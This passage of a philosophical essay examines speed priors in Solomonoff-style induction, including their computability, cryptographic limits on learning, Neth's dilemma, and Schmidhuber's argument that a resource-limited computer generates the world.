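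Schmidhuber accepts the consequence, putting the chance that the data will extend beyond what the current phase of FAST can produce at no more than one half. He applies this to the expected lifespan of the universe. Any prior that satisfies the 1/t bound has the same consequence, so it does not depend on the details of S_Fast or S_Kt. Rescaling the predictions so that another bit always comes would avoid the consequence but break the bound, because strings of more than a million bits would then have a total probability of one, although no program can print any of them in a million steps.

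Such a prior can still predict, even though the probability it gives the true sequence approaches zero as the sequence grows, because prediction depends on ratios. To predict the next bit after x, one compares S_Kt(x0) with S_Kt(x1), which are both positive for any finite x. How well the prior predicts depends on how fast the probability of the true sequence falls. If a program prints the first n bits in n^3 steps, their probability falls no faster than a constant divided by n^3, which corresponds to the 60 bits of loss in a million symbols.

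Filan and colleagues state the requirement more generally. A prior will learn a source if it gives each string of n bits at least the source's probability divided by some factor that grows more slowly than any exponential. The requirement can't be much weaker, because a prior that treats every bit as a fair coin toss gives every n-bit string at least 1/2^n of the probability any source gives it, yet never learns anything.

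The predictor does need to keep weighing all the hypotheses. Some reasoners would rather follow the single most probable program until it makes a mistake. With M's weights and a deterministic source, the number of errors this causes is limited, because only finitely many programs are as short as the true one or shorter, and each wrong one can cause at most one error before the data refute it. Under a speed prior, the true program's Levin cost increases with every doubling of its running time, so more and more programs have a low enough Levin cost to compete with it, and this argument no longer gives a fixed limit on the number of errors.

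### What a reasoner expects from further computation

A prior also affects what a reasoner expects to discover by thinking longer about the data she already has. Herrmann and Schmidhuber (2026), in *Interestingness as an Inductive Heuristic for Future Compression Progress*, study this by tracking the length of the shortest program that prints some fixed data x within a given time limit. With very little time, the shortest such program contains a copy of x. A higher limit may allow a shorter program. Each drop in length is a discovery of some regularity in x that was too slow to exploit under the earlier limit. They ask how well past drops predict future ones, because a learning system that chooses its own training data has to judge in advance which data are worth more computation.

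The answer depends on whether x came from a length prior, an algorithmic prior or a speed prior. A length prior gives the same probability to all strings of the same length, and an algorithmic prior works like M on a machine whose programs halt. Under these two priors, the probability of another drop falls exponentially with the time since the last one, if we measure time on a scale based on the Busy Beaver function. This function, BB(i), is the largest number of steps that any i-bit program can take before it halts. Going from i to i + 1 on this scale raises the time limit from BB(i) to BB(i + 1), which soon becomes an enormous increase.

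On this scale, a counting theorem by Vereshchagin and Shen applies. About 2^(k-i) strings have a shortest program of k bits and make their last drop at position i. Each has a probability of about 2^(-k) under the algorithmic prior, so their total probability is about 2^(-i). Suppose the last drop seen so far was at position a and the search has reached position b. The odds against another drop are then about 2^(b-a) to 1. For a gap of 20 positions, that is about a million to one, although the theorem determines the odds only up to a factor polynomial in the length of x.

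The length prior leads to the same exponential decline, but it makes further drops less probable and smaller on average. Suppose the best program found so far is 100 bits longer than the current position on the scale. Another drop is then about 99 times as probable under the algorithmic prior as under the length prior. If a drop occurs, the average saving is about 50 bits under the algorithmic prior and about two bits under the length prior.

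Under the speed prior, the expected saving from further computation is about zero. The argument is the same except that the speed prior divides the weight of each string by the running time of its shortest program, which is about BB(i). This multiplies the odds against another drop, previously about 2^(b-a) to 1, by BB(b)/BB(a). BB grows faster than any computable function, so this factor dominates. A reasoner with a speed prior will assume that the shortest description she has found is the shortest there is. If the data come from a slow program, she will give up before finding it, even if she has computing time left.

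Herrmann and Schmidhuber define their speed prior by the formula for S_Fast, but in their proof they penalize length only once, as in S_Kt. The main result still holds, because the Busy Beaver factor far outweighs a second length penalty. But the second penalty would change a secondary result, the average saving if another drop occurs despite the odds. They calculate a saving of about half the remaining gap, whereas a double penalty would favour the shortest programs and give a saving of nearly all of it.

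They acknowledge that the near-zero figure is partly an artifact of Busy Beaver running times, which no physical computer could ever reach. To see what happens with realistic ones, they ran every program up to a certain size on three simple systems that can each serve as a universal computer:

- about 120 million programs for 2-tag systems, which repeatedly delete symbols from the front of a string and add others at the end
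- about 34 million starting states for Rule 110, a row of cells that update according to their neighbours (here a ring of 512 cells)
- about 2.3 billion programs of up to 11 instructions in Brainfuck, a programming language with very few commands

Each run had a limit of 100,000 steps. When several programs produced the same output at different speeds, the study recorded how the shortest program for that output changed as the time limit rose. It also weighted those outputs by each prior in turn.

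In all three systems, the average remaining compression shrank as the time since the last drop increased. The speed prior was much less distinctive than in the theory, especially in Rule 110, where no programs have very short running times. This is partly because the time penalty can differ by at most 17 bits between two programs when running times range from one step to 100,000, and by less if even the fastest programs are fairly slow. A speed prior therefore strongly discourages further search only when some of the shorter programs still to be found are vastly slower than those already tried.

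## Whether the penalty makes inference tractable

The pragmatic case for a time penalty is that a usable theory of induction needs a computable prior. The speed priors are computable, whereas no computer can calculate M's probabilities exactly or determine how close an approximation is. Filan and colleagues call computability the major advantage of S_Fast over M. But a prior counts as computable however long the calculation takes, and Schmidhuber's proof that S_Fast is computable gave no limit on that time.

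### Why a computer can calculate a speed prior

A reasoner who approximates S_Fast(x) can know when to stop, unlike one who approximates M(x) by running programs side by side. After the first k phases of FAST, all the later phases together can add at most 2^(-k), so after 20 phases her total is within about a millionth of the true value. Prediction depends on ratios, so she has to continue until 2^(-k) is small compared with the total, say one per cent of it.

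How soon this happens depends on the data. Some program can always copy out the n bits of data x, so S_Fast(x) is never much smaller than 2^(-2n), and a little over 2n phases are enough. That takes about 2^(2n) steps times a polynomial, which is exponential in n. For 100 bits without any pattern, that is more than 10^60 steps.

S_Kt is harder to calculate because it penalizes length only once, which leaves more weight on long programs. After k phases, FAST has not tried any program longer than k bits. As many as 2^(k+1) programs of k + 1 bits might print x, and if each took only about k steps, they would add about 1/k in total. Filan and colleagues can therefore guarantee only that the missing weight is at most 2/(k+1). Getting this bound below a millionth takes about two million phases instead of 20, and each phase takes about twice as long as the one before. For arbitrary data, their method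 needs doubly exponential time, meaning the exponent itself grows exponentially with n.

Random sampling would be much faster than trying every program in turn. The reasoner can feed the reference machine random bits and score each run 1/t if it prints x after t steps and 0 if it never does. S_Kt(x) is the expected score, which she can estimate by averaging over many runs. Runs of more than T steps contribute at most 1/T to the expected score, so she can cut them off at a suitable T. The number of runs she needs is roughly proportional to 1/S_Kt(x), which is at most exponential in n. Her estimate is then very likely, but not certain, to be close.

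The calculation is shorter for data that have a short, fast program, because their probability is higher and the missing weight becomes negligible sooner. These are the upper limits that Filan and colleagues prove:

| Data | Time to approximate S_Fast | Time to approximate S_Kt |
|---|---|---|
| Any n bits | Exponential | Doubly exponential |
| The first n bits of a sequence that some program prints in polynomial time | Polynomial | Exponential |

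Sampling would reduce the last entry to polynomial time too. But a polynomial upper bound can still be too large to be practical, because it includes a factor that grows exponentially with the length of the program. Suppose a 50-bit program prints 1,000 bits in a million steps. S_Fast gives these data a probability of at least about 10^(-36), so the upper bound is more than 10^36 steps. A computer that performed 10^18 steps a second would need about 30 billion years to perform that many. To predict the next bit, the reasoner must also estimate the probability of the wrong continuation, which is lower still. This raises the bound by a factor of about n^4, which is a trillion for n = 1,000 bits.

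### The adversarial sequence

Filan and colleagues also prove that no algorithm can approximate either speed prior in polynomial time on all data. Their proof adapts Putnam's construction. If an algorithm could approximate S_Kt to within one per cent in polynomial time, we could use it to build a sequence one bit at a time. At each step, we would use the algorithm to estimate the probability of each possible next bit, then choose the bit with the lower estimate, or 1 if the estimates were equal.

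If each step takes n^3 operations, the first n bits take about n^4. A polynomial-time program therefore prints this sequence, so S_Kt must predict it well. If the program is 500 bits long, the loss bound from the previous section limits S_Kt's log loss to about 580 bits over the first million symbols. But we always chose the bit to which the algorithm gave the lower probability. Since the algorithm's estimates are within one per cent of the true values, S_Kt can't have given the chosen bit a probability above about 50.5 per cent. It must have lost nearly one bit per symbol, or more than 900,000 bits in total. This contradicts the bound, so the algorithm cannot exist. A similar argument applies to S_Fast.

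The proof applies not just to speed priors but to any class of sequences where, for every predictor as easy to compute as the class's members, the class contains the sequence built to defeat that predictor. A predictor that does well on the whole class must therefore be harder to compute than anything in it. Putnam's argument against computable predictors is the case in which the class contains every computable sequence.

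Ebtekar and colleagues note that adding the adversarial sequence to the predictor's list of hypotheses produces a new predictor with an adversarial sequence of its own, and that adding many such hypotheses makes the predictor much slower. A time penalty therefore can't close the gap between the difficulty of the data and the difficulty of predicting them, although it makes the gap finite.

The gap can be much narrower if the class has a fixed limit, such as n^3 steps. A predictor for this class may take n^4 or n^5 steps, and its adversarial sequence then falls outside the class. Vovk's 1989 predictor uses this fact.

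### Hidden seeds

Cryptography gives a reason to doubt that most data from fast programs is easy to predict, even leaving aside artificial cases like the adversarial sequence. A *one-way function* is easy to compute but hard to invert. A polynomial-time algorithm calculates f(s) from s, but given f(s) for a random s, no polynomial-time algorithm has more than a negligible chance of finding an input with that output. Nobody has proved that such functions exist, and a proof would settle whether P equals NP, but much of modern cryptography relies on them.

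One can build a pseudorandom generator from any one-way function. The generator is a fast program that stretches a short random seed into a long string that no polynomial-time algorithm can distinguish from coin tosses. An efficient predictor that did noticeably better than guessing on these strings could distinguish them from coin tosses, so no such predictor exists.

Suppose a 100-bit generator with a 256-bit seed prints a million bits in 2^40 steps. The Levin cost of the output is at most 396 bits, so a reasoner with the exact probabilities of S_Kt would make fewer than 400 errors. If the generator is secure, a reasoner with realistic computing power will make about half a million. The data identify the seed after a few hundred bits, but finding it by trial and error could take about 2^256 attempts. S_Fast's polynomial time limit for such data doesn't help, because it contains a factor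 of 2^712, twice the program's length including the seed in the exponent. (The exact theorems let the seed grow with the amount of data, since trying every seed of a fixed length takes a fixed number of attempts.)

A time penalty depends on how long a program takes to run forwards, from its seed to the data, but a learner has to work backwards from the data. *Non-Trivial Zero-Knowledge Implies One-Way Functions* (2026) states when this is feasible, in a theorem that it credits to Russell Impagliazzo and Leonid Levin (1990): *universal extrapolation* is possible if and only if one-way functions do not exist. The theorem concerns samplers, which are polynomial-time programs that turn an input x and some random bits r into an output. Universal extrapolation is possible if, for every sampler and every polynomial p, there is an efficient algorithm that takes x and the output and proposes random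 bits that could have produced it. The joint distribution of the proposed bits and the output must be within 1/p(n) of the joint distribution of the real bits and the output, for infinitely many input lengths n and every x of length n. The algorithm may use different built-in information for each n.

Such an algorithm would be enough for prediction, because one could run the sampler on the proposed bits and see what it prints next. The definition also allows a different algorithm for each sampler. If one-way functions exist, a learner may therefore fail even when she knows which program produced the data and lacks only its random bits. Preferring fast hypotheses can't help her, since she already has the right hypothesis except for those bits. If one-way functions don't exist, the pragmatic case is much stronger, because efficient learners could extrapolate the typical output of any given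 fast sampler, at least at infinitely many lengths.

Finding the best fast hypothesis faces the same obstacle. *On One-way Functions and Kolmogorov Complexity* (2020) considers the length of the shortest program that prints a string within a polynomial time limit. It proves that universal extrapolation is infeasible exactly when this length is mildly hard to calculate on average, meaning that every efficient method gets the length wrong for at least a small but noticeable share of strings.

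Still, assuming that the world is computationally limited can make some problems learnable. In *Learning with Simulators* (2026), a learner has to label a series of cases produced by an unknown polynomial-time process, and her labels are compared with those of a fixed class of rules. She doesn't know the process in advance, but she needs only a bounded overhead relative to the computation required to simulate it. How fast she learns depends on the process's time-bounded complexity. This doesn't conflict with the cryptographic result, because she has to label the cases, not predict the next one.

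### Other routes to a usable predictor

Vovk's method differs from the speed priors mainly in limiting how much of a program the machine may read. In his theorem, as Filan and colleagues describe it, this limit is logarithmic in n, the number of bits of data. With a limit of 3 log2 n bits, the machine reads about 60 bits of program after a million bits of data, so it must distinguish at most about 10^18 possibilities. If the limit grew in proportion to n, the number of possibilities would grow exponentially. The logarithmic limit also explains why the method can be efficient even if one-way functions exist, since the machine cannot read all of a program with a 256-bit seed until there are about 2^85 bits of data.

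*Turing-Universal Learners with Optimal Scaling Laws* (2021) describes a learner with a similar limitation. Given n examples, it does about as well as the best of the first log n Turing machines in a standard list would do with 99 per cent of the examples. The k-th machine is therefore included only after about e^k examples. A learning method with a 50-bit description is roughly 2^50 places down the list, so the guarantee would cover it only after more than e^(10^15) examples. The learner is universal only as n goes to infinity, and for any realistic amount of data it considers a few dozen machines at most.

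Many statisticians avoid searching through programs. Under the *minimum description length* principle, they choose a code for hypotheses, such as polynomials with coefficients of a given precision. They then pick the hypothesis for which the hypothesis and the data encoded with its help have the shortest total length. If the code is easy to work with, this requires no penalty for running time. But the choice of code determines which patterns count as simple. Sterkenburg points out that every computable predictor corresponds to some way of measuring description length, so the advice to prefer short descriptions is empty until someone defends a particular code.

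A reasoner might instead keep M as her standard and, when she must act, use the best approximation she has so far. This is called anytime approximation. Sterkenburg asks how she decides when to stop. If she follows a computable rule, the result is a computable predictor, which fails on a sequence designed to defeat it. If her rule is not computable, her predictions aren't really computable either. This is a good objection to claiming that the approximation has M's guarantee, but it doesn't show that the approximation is useless.

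Anytime approximation and speed priors can involve nearly the same calculations. A reasoner with M as her standard might run the first 40 phases of FAST and ignore every program that hasn't finished, just as a reasoner with S_Fast would. The reasoner with S_Fast thinks the unfinished programs have almost no weight, while the reasoner with M only admits that she hasn't got to them. Ebtekar and colleagues describe a practical approximation of M, in which Jordi Grau-Moya and others trained a neural network on data from random programs run with a time limit.

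*From Entropy to Epiplexity* (2026) defines *epiplexity* as the structure that an observer with limited computation can learn from data, and separates it from time-bounded entropy, the part that looks random to such an observer. A pseudorandom generator's output counts as time-bounded entropy even though a short, fast program produces it. S_Kt would classify the million bits from the earlier example as highly regular because their Levin cost is below 400 bits, but an observer who can't find the seed is better off treating them as noise. Epiplexity is meant for selecting and transforming data to learn from, not for use as a prior. But it limits the observer's computing time, which is what matters for tractability, whereas a speed prior penalizes the running time of the program that generates the data.

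### Neth's dilemma

All these methods give up some of what made M attractive. Neth (2022), in *A Dilemma for Solomonoff Prediction*, argues that this undermines the usual defence of Solomonoff induction. Critics object that M depends on an arbitrary choice of reference machine and that no one can compute it. Defenders reply to the first objection that the choice matters less as data accumulate, because the priors for different machines almost surely converge on the same predictions. They reply to the second that one can approximate M. Neth accepts each reply for the sake of argument but denies that a defender can use both.

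The argument starts from a standard theorem that two priors converge if whatever has positive probability under one also has positive probability under the other. Solomonoff priors meet this condition because each dominates the others. Two computable approximations, p and q, may not. Neth assumes that both are proper probability distributions, since incoherent credences expose a reasoner to sure losses. By Putnam's argument, p gives probability zero to some computable sequence, the one that always goes against its predictions. But q may give that sequence positive probability and give zero to a different one, so convergence is no longer guaranteed. Neth also cites a result by Nielsen and Stewart (2018) that at least one of two reasoners with these priors must give positive probability to the two of them moving towards maximal disagreement as they see the same evidence.

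The approximations could differ because they use different reference machines or because they cut off the same machine's programs in different ways. Some arbitrariness would therefore remain even if everyone agreed on the one natural machine. A defender could accept only approximations that give probability zero to the same things. But these would all exclude some computable sequences from the start, which is the kind of assumption that Solomonoff induction was supposed to avoid.

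One reply is that the approximations are only tools for working out what M recommends, and that the reasoner's real credences are those of M, which do converge. Neth grants that this would solve the problem if a reasoner could have M as her prior. But Neth finds it plausible that any physical reasoner can only represent and act on a computable prior. If so, perhaps nothing about her makes M her prior rather than the approximation she uses.

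Ebtekar and colleagues answer the worry about reference machines differently, by supplying the machine with all the information the reasoner already has, including descriptions of any other machines she might prefer. They prove that M on this enriched machine does worse than another predictor by at most a constant plus the information that the predictor's code contains about the data beyond what the reasoner had. This makes the choice of machine less arbitrary, but the enriched M is still incomputable, so the other half of the dilemma remains. They say that a learner with limited resources can't commit to a universal prior at the start and has to build up its assumptions as it finds new candidate programs. That seems a realistic picture of inquiry, but Putnam's argument still applies if a computable rule governs the whole process.

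The dilemma also applies to the speed priors, since they are computable, but Filan and colleagues' theorem implies a limited kind of convergence. If two reference machines can simulate each other with a polynomial slowdown, the versions of S_Kt defined on them both learn every source whose probabilities one can estimate in polynomial time. On data from such a source, the average difference between their predictions therefore shrinks towards zero. This agreement depends on the assumption that the world's data come from such a source. Neth concludes that Bayesians can hope to converge only if they share substantive assumptions beyond computability, and with a speed prior that assumption is at least explicit.

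### What the pragmatic case establishes

A time penalty lets a reasoner stop calculating at some point and know how large her remaining error is. But this is her error in calculating S_Fast or S_Kt. Someone who accepts M could run the same programs for the same time, but she would have no justification for ignoring the rest. The penalty makes the calculation finite by changing the quantity she calculates, so it can't show that ignoring the slow programs was justified.

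A time penalty also isn't enough to make the calculation short. FAST needs about 2^Kt(x) steps to find a program that prints the data, so the search is practical only if the program is both short and fast. A reasoner with limited time may have to stop before she reaches longer or slower programs. Whether convenience could also justify believing that slow programs are less likely to be true is a separate question.

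## The argument that the world is cheaply computed

Schmidhuber also argues that slow programs are less likely to be true. He suggests that a computer generated the world, and that computers don't have unlimited time. If this is right, a reasoner should penalize slow programs in her beliefs even if she has unlimited computing power herself.

### The Great Programmer

The argument grew out of an earlier one that had no time penalty. In *A Computer Scientist's View of Life, the Universe, and Everything*, Schmidhuber (1997) imagines a "Great Programmer" who runs every possible universe on one big computer. A universe counts as possible if it changes in discrete time steps and its state at each step can be described in a finite number of bits. The computer runs the first program in its list at every second step, the second program at every second remaining step, and so on, so every program eventually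 gets as much time as it needs.

Schmidhuber asks how likely it is that a short program generates our world, and he answers with a version of the Solomonoff prior. This prior doesn't depend on running time, because the programmer "does not worry about computation time". Running time doesn't affect the inhabitants either, since they experience only their world's local time and can't tell how many instructions the computer needs for each moment of their lives.

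By 2000, in *Algorithmic Theories of Everything*, Schmidhuber had given the programmer a budget. The new argument has five premises:

1. The whole history of our world is the output of a program.
2. One computer runs all such programs, including ours.
3. This computer has limited resources, and its programmer uses the most efficient method of running everything.
4. The chance that the programmer spends a given amount of computation is inversely proportional to that amount.
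5. The probability that an observer finds herself in a particular history is proportional to the prior probability that this process gives it.

Observers should therefore expect to live in a history that takes little computation. The 1997 argument already had a computer running every world, so the time penalty depends on what premises 3 and 4 add.

### A world that a program prints

Premise 1 is stronger than Solomonoff induction requires. M can learn a world that involves chance if a program can calculate the probabilities. Schmidhuber requires a program that prints the history itself, so anything that looks random must come from a pseudorandom generator. He argues that no physical evidence contradicts this and that a world with a finite description is simpler than one without. Physicists calculate with real numbers, most of which no program can print, but he replies that they have only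 ever manipulated finite strings of symbols. That is true of their proofs, but it doesn't show that what the proofs describe is finite.

*Can we debug the Universe?* (2009) objects that believers in a computable universe assume that it contains nothing incomputable, and that their case depends on space and time being granular. *The universe as quantum computer* (2013) rejects the best-known version of the idea, Konrad Zuse and Edward Fredkin's proposal in the 1960s that the universe is a giant cellular automaton. A cellular automaton is a grid of cells that each have finitely many states and update according to their own state and their neighbours'. Rejecting the automaton doesn't refute premise 1, because an ordinary computer can also simulate a quantum one. But every known general method is exponentially slow, so a universe that is a quantum computer might have a short program that takes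 very long to run.

### Running every world, or none

Schmidhuber's reason in 1997 for running all the programs instead of just ours was that it takes less information. A very short program can run every universe, whereas most individual universes are too noisy to have a short description. In 2000 he added that choosing one universe at random would require a source of true randomness, which would itself need explaining, but running them all requires no such source.

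Both reasons have the programmer use more time in order to save information, which is odd if he is short of time. If a 50-bit program prints our history, FAST (the procedure that runs all programs in phases, doubling the time in each) takes up to about 2^51 times as long to print it as that program would alone. A programmer who wanted our world and had limited time would run only that program. Premises 2 and 3 fit together better if he doesn't know which program he wants, and Schmidhuber does suggest that we may be an accidental by-product of a search for something else.

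Perhaps a universe can exist without anyone running a program to compute it. The physicist Max Tegmark proposed an ensemble of universes made up of all self-consistent mathematical structures. If such a structure contains observers simply because of its mathematical form, in the way that a triangle has three angles whether or not anyone draws it, then their existence requires no computation and premise 3 does not apply. This view gets some support from the fact that the inhabitants of a computed universe cannot tell how fast the computer runs. A pause of a billion years between two steps would make no difference to them, and the program already determines the next step. Someone who thinks that running the program matters can reply that if the pause never ends, the later steps never happen. It is hard to see what observation could settle this.

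Schmidhuber replies to Tegmark that infinitely many structures can't all have the same positive probability, so we need weights based on complexity, which the framework of programs provides. This is a good reason to use some weighting, but M would be enough. He adds that the framework is the obvious one for asking how to simulate all universes most efficiently. On Tegmark's view, though, that question has no bearing on which universes exist.

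### What the outer computer is like

Even if a computer runs our world, we know very little about that computer's limits. *Introducing the Computable Universe* (2012) observes that a computer that generated every possible universe would apparently have to be several times larger than ours. It would have to be outside our universe, where our physics may not apply. Schmidhuber cites an estimate that our universe permits at most 10^51 operations per second per kilogram, but he allows the programmer to exceed it. An observer can infer from her own existence only that the computer had enough resources to produce her, which sets a lower limit on those resources but no upper limit.

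The kind of computer matters as well as its size. A correspondent on the everything-list, an email group for discussing theories on which all possible universes exist, raised this problem in December 2000. Suppose the outer computer can duplicate itself, and each copy can do the same. It could then split whenever a program needs another bit, with one copy reading 0 and the other reading 1. In phase i it could run every program of up to 2^i bits for 2^i steps in only about 2^i units of time. The correspondent pointed out that a speed prior based on this procedure would also satisfy Schmidhuber's postulate.

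This prior would differ from S_Fast. A program that takes t steps would first print its data in phase log2 t, regardless of its length. The weight of the phase would then penalize only time, and the weight within the phase would penalize length once. Together they give about 2^(-length)/t, the formula for S_Kt. If the prior is supposed to describe the outer computer, the choice between the two speed priors depends on whether that computer can copy itself.

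The difference affects what an observer should believe about chance, as Dai (2000) had explained to the list a day earlier. He compares two programs that simulate our laws of physics. Program X reads a random bit from its tape whenever a chance event occurs, and program Y, which is slightly longer, gets these bits from a pseudorandom generator. Under M, each sequence of a thousand chance events has a probability of 2^(-1000), but there are 2^1000 of them, so the programs that begin with X together keep the small advantage over Y that they get from X's shorter length. S_Fast penalizes every bit twice, which lowers the probability of each sequence to roughly 2^(-2000), so the 2^1000 sequences together fall behind Y by a factor of roughly 2^1000. Dai considers this a reason to reject S_Fast. He notes that if all randomness were pseudorandom, one could in principle compute the history of the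 universe from a single tea leaf.

Schmidhuber wrote that even priors without a time penalty give truly random universes vanishing probability. Dai replied that each such universe has vanishing probability, but all of them together do not. The duplicating computer supports Dai, because it removes the second length penalty, which lets X regain its lead.

Schmidhuber (2000) replied to the duplication example that his theory assumes nothing more powerful than Turing machines, that endless duplication leads to uncountable sets, and that there is no evidence we need such sets to explain the world. But at any finite time the computer would have made only finitely many copies. He could have replied instead that the copies together perform far more operations than FAST does, so they have no advantage if the limit is on total operations rather than elapsed time. The appeal to simplicity is more of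 a problem for his own argument, since the computer he described in 1997, which keeps running, seems simpler than one with a limit.

### Why the chance should fall as 1/t

Schmidhuber supports premise 4 by claiming that a programmer's probability of investing in a search "tends to decrease with growing search costs", but this doesn't establish how fast it decreases. In 2003 he argued only that a machine that generates our data plausibly has a resource problem, which doesn't determine the rate either.

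How strongly an observer should favor histories with low Levin costs depends heavily on how quickly the programmer's chance of reaching later phases falls. Suppose two histories fit everything she has seen, one with a Levin cost of 50 bits and the other with a cost of 100. FAST prints the first in phase 50 and the second in phase 100. If the programmer's chance of reaching each phase is half his chance of reaching the one before, then given that he reached phase 50, the probability that he also reached phase 100 is 2^(-50). The observer can be practically certain that she lives in the first history. If his chance of reaching phase i is instead 1/i, the same conditional probability is one half. Under both assumptions, computations with higher Levin costs are less likely. But if she knew that he had enough resources to reach phase 1,000, the limit on his resources would give her no reason to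 prefer either history.

Finney (2005) quotes a more general complaint from another member of the list, Paddy Leahy, that we can get any answer we like by picking the right measure over universes. Leahy suspects that if our universe were obviously very complex, people would be writing papers in defence of "natural" measures that reward complexity. His complaint was about the universal prior, but it seems stronger against a speed prior, because someone also has to choose how fast probability falls with computation time.

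### Counting copies

When the computer runs both histories, an observer who could be in either might divide her credence according to how often each one occurs. FAST restarts its programs in every phase. By the end of phase 1,000, the first program to print the 50-bit history has printed it 951 times, and the first program to print the 100-bit history has printed it 901 times, so the odds on this count are nearly even.

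But other programs print the same histories, including programs that read some extra bits and ignore them. Each extra bit doubles the number of such programs and halves the time that each one gets. Programs for the history that takes less time to compute can read about 50 more of these bits and still finish, so that history has roughly 2^50 times as many copies. If every copy counts, the observer should use the weights of S_Kt, however large the programmer's budget is. This would make premise 4 unnecessary, but it would require treating programs that do exactly the same thing as separate places where she might be.

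The result also depends on how the computer divides its time. Under the 1997 schedule, step t of the k-th program runs after about 2^k × t steps of the whole computation. Doubling a program's running time therefore delays it only as much as moving it one place down the list. Even a million-fold difference in speed is equivalent to only about 20 places, which hardly matters when there are about 2^50 programs of 50 bits. In the long run the numbers of copies approach the weights of M, with no time penalty.

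Schmidhuber himself notes that this schedule has the same order of complexity as FAST, so premise 3 does not exclude it as inefficient. Both are slower than the fastest program for any given history by at most a constant factor. For a 50-bit program, that factor is about 2^51 with FAST and at least 2^(2^50) with the older schedule. A programmer with limited computing time would have good reason to care about the difference, but the theorem that FAST is optimal ignores constant factors.

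*Algorithmic Theories of Everything* supports premise 5 with Bayes' rule. An observer knows that she is in one of the universes compatible with her existence, and her probability for each is its prior probability, rescaled so that the total is one. In *relevance of the real measure*, a message on the everything-list, the writer, apparently Dai, denies that this settles how to act. He asks why, even if he believed that a Great Programmer was running FAST, he should care about each universe in proportion to its speed prior instead of some other measure. If all the histories exist, an agent's choices affect many of them at once, and the weights could express how much she cares about each. The time penalty would then be part of her values. This doesn't tell a person what she should expect to see next, but it shows that accepting the story about the programmer doesn't by itself commit anyone to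 weighting universes by computation time when making decisions.

### Versions without a programmer

Civilizations inside some universe could take the programmer's place. Suppose they simulate many worlds and spend the same total amount of computing on each kind. If one kind takes a thousand times as much computing per run as another, they will produce a thousandth as many copies of it. An observer who thinks she is probably in a simulation, and equally likely to be in any copy, then has a reason to divide by t. This explains the exponent better than Schmidhuber's premise does, because a fixed amount of computing produces copies in inverse proportion to the computing each one takes.

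This argument supports a time penalty only if civilizations devote as much computing to worlds that need little computation as to worlds that need a lot, and we have no particular reason to expect that. They might use most of their computing on the more demanding worlds because those are more interesting or more useful. The argument also doesn't support a time penalty on hypotheses about a world that nobody is simulating.

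Simulated civilizations may run simulations of their own. *Understanding and justifying Solomonoff induction*, a forum discussion, includes the suggestion that the probability of being in a simulation depends on how much computing power each simulated world has compared with its parent. The chain of simulations within simulations can be long only if each world has nearly as much as its parent. Schmidhuber found that a programmer inside one of FAST's universes can run FAST with only a constant slowdown, provided that computing the first n moments of that universe takes a number of steps proportional to n. These slowdowns multiply, however, so if each level is ten times slower than the one above, a world 20 levels down runs 10^20 times slower than the first. Long chains also favour worlds whose inhabitants can build powerful computers, and those need not be the ones that take the least computation.

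Another version gives each observer less weight the more steps the computer takes per observer. This rule can favour a universe that a speed prior would penalize. Suppose one universe takes a thousand times as many steps as another but contains a million times as many observers. A speed prior would penalize it for its longer total running time, while this rule favours it because it has a thousand times as many observers per step.

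The rule also favours crude simulations. The way to produce an observer's experiences with the least computation may be to simulate only what she looks at and omit the rest of the world. If she became confident that she was in such a simulation, she would have to doubt the physics from which she learned what computers can do and how much computation a simulation needs, which would weaken her reasons for believing in the simulation. A defender of the rule could exclude these cases by counting only observers in complete worlds, but a penalty on computation time gives no reason to do so.

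### Efficient laws as a discovery

Few people could be certain of all five premises, and even slight doubt greatly weakens the penalty. A reasoner who thinks the argument has a 50 per cent chance of being sound, and would otherwise use M, can average S_Kt and M. Each program's weight is then between half and all of its weight in M, so differences in running time can change the odds between two programs by at most a factor of two. A program that prints the digits of π from position 2^(2^100) onward takes at least about 2^(2^100) steps by any known method. S_Kt alone would penalize it by the base-2 logarithm of that number, about 2^100 bits, but the average penalizes it by only one bit. A million-step program would get nearly its full 20-bit penalty only if the reasoner were about 99.9999 per cent sure of the argument.

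Hal Finney (2002) asked the everything-list whether it isn't an empirical question which of the two priors is right. The weaker claim that our laws of nature happen to be efficient to compute is empirical. Schmidhuber describes laws under which, if a fixed number of bits describes the state of the world, a computer might calculate each state from the one before in time proportional to that number, perhaps using many simple processors that each interact with only a few neighbours. Such laws could hold whether or not anyone runs them on a computer.

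A reasoner who starts with M can learn this. Suppose her data come from many separate phenomena, each with its own law, and all the laws are fast. A predictor that applies the rescaled S_Kt afresh to each phenomenon might save five bits on each one compared with the other hypotheses in M. This predictor is computable, so it is itself one of the hypotheses in M. If its program is 500 bits longer than those of its main rivals, it will have made up the difference after a hundred phenomena, and she will then expect the next law to be fast too. If the next few laws turn out to be slow, the same mechanism will lower her confidence. (The numbers are invented, but the reasoning is the same as for any other regularity that M can learn.)

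A reasoner who uses M judges how likely a new law is to be fast to compute by how often earlier laws were. A reasoner who starts with a speed prior expects the law to be fast before seeing any others. The two could make similar predictions in a world like ours, but the first would be more willing to accept that some new phenomenon takes a lot of computation.

Either reasoner should treat the long record of efficient laws as weaker evidence than it looks, because the record is biased. Physicists can test a law only if they can work out some of its consequences, so the laws they have confirmed are mostly ones that are feasible to compute, at least in simple cases. A world with many slow laws might give its inhabitants a similar list of successes, along with many phenomena that they attribute to noise.

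## What physics says about a cheaply computed world

If a fast program generates the world, we might be able to tell from observations. In 2000, Schmidhuber derived predictions from S_Fast about random events, the branches of the quantum world and the age of the universe. By 2003 he had added one about quantum computers. Experiments provide evidence on some of these predictions, though it is usually indirect.

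### What Schmidhuber predicts

Schmidhuber predicts that everything that looks random comes from a short, fast pseudorandom generator. His main example is beta decay, in which a neutron turns into a proton, an electron and an antineutrino. Standard quantum mechanics gives only the probability that a neutron will decay within a given time. According to Schmidhuber, a simple rule determines exactly when each neutron decays, and the same rule may connect the decays of neutrons that are far apart. He adds that the rule can't be too trivial, because then the universe might be too simple for observers like us to evolve.

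This prediction depends on S_Fast's double penalty for program length. Dai's comparison in the previous section showed that truly random histories keep their combined weight if length counts only once. A reasoner who uses S_Kt therefore has no particular reason to expect a hidden generator. Evidence against such a generator would count against S_Fast but not against S_Kt.

Schmidhuber applies the same reasoning to Hugh Everett's many-worlds interpretation, on which every possible outcome of a quantum measurement occurs in some branch of the world. He thinks there are only different programs whose outputs agree for a while and then diverge, not a world that splits, and that an observer should expect to be in a history that a short and fast program computes. Quantum mechanics gives all 2^1000 results of a thousand fair measurements the same probability, whereas S_Fast gives most of the probability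 to the few that a fast program can produce from a short seed. Zeros and ones could still be equally common, so the difference would show only in subtler patterns. He suggested looking for such patterns in existing data on entangled particles, whose measurement results are correlated even when the particles are far apart.

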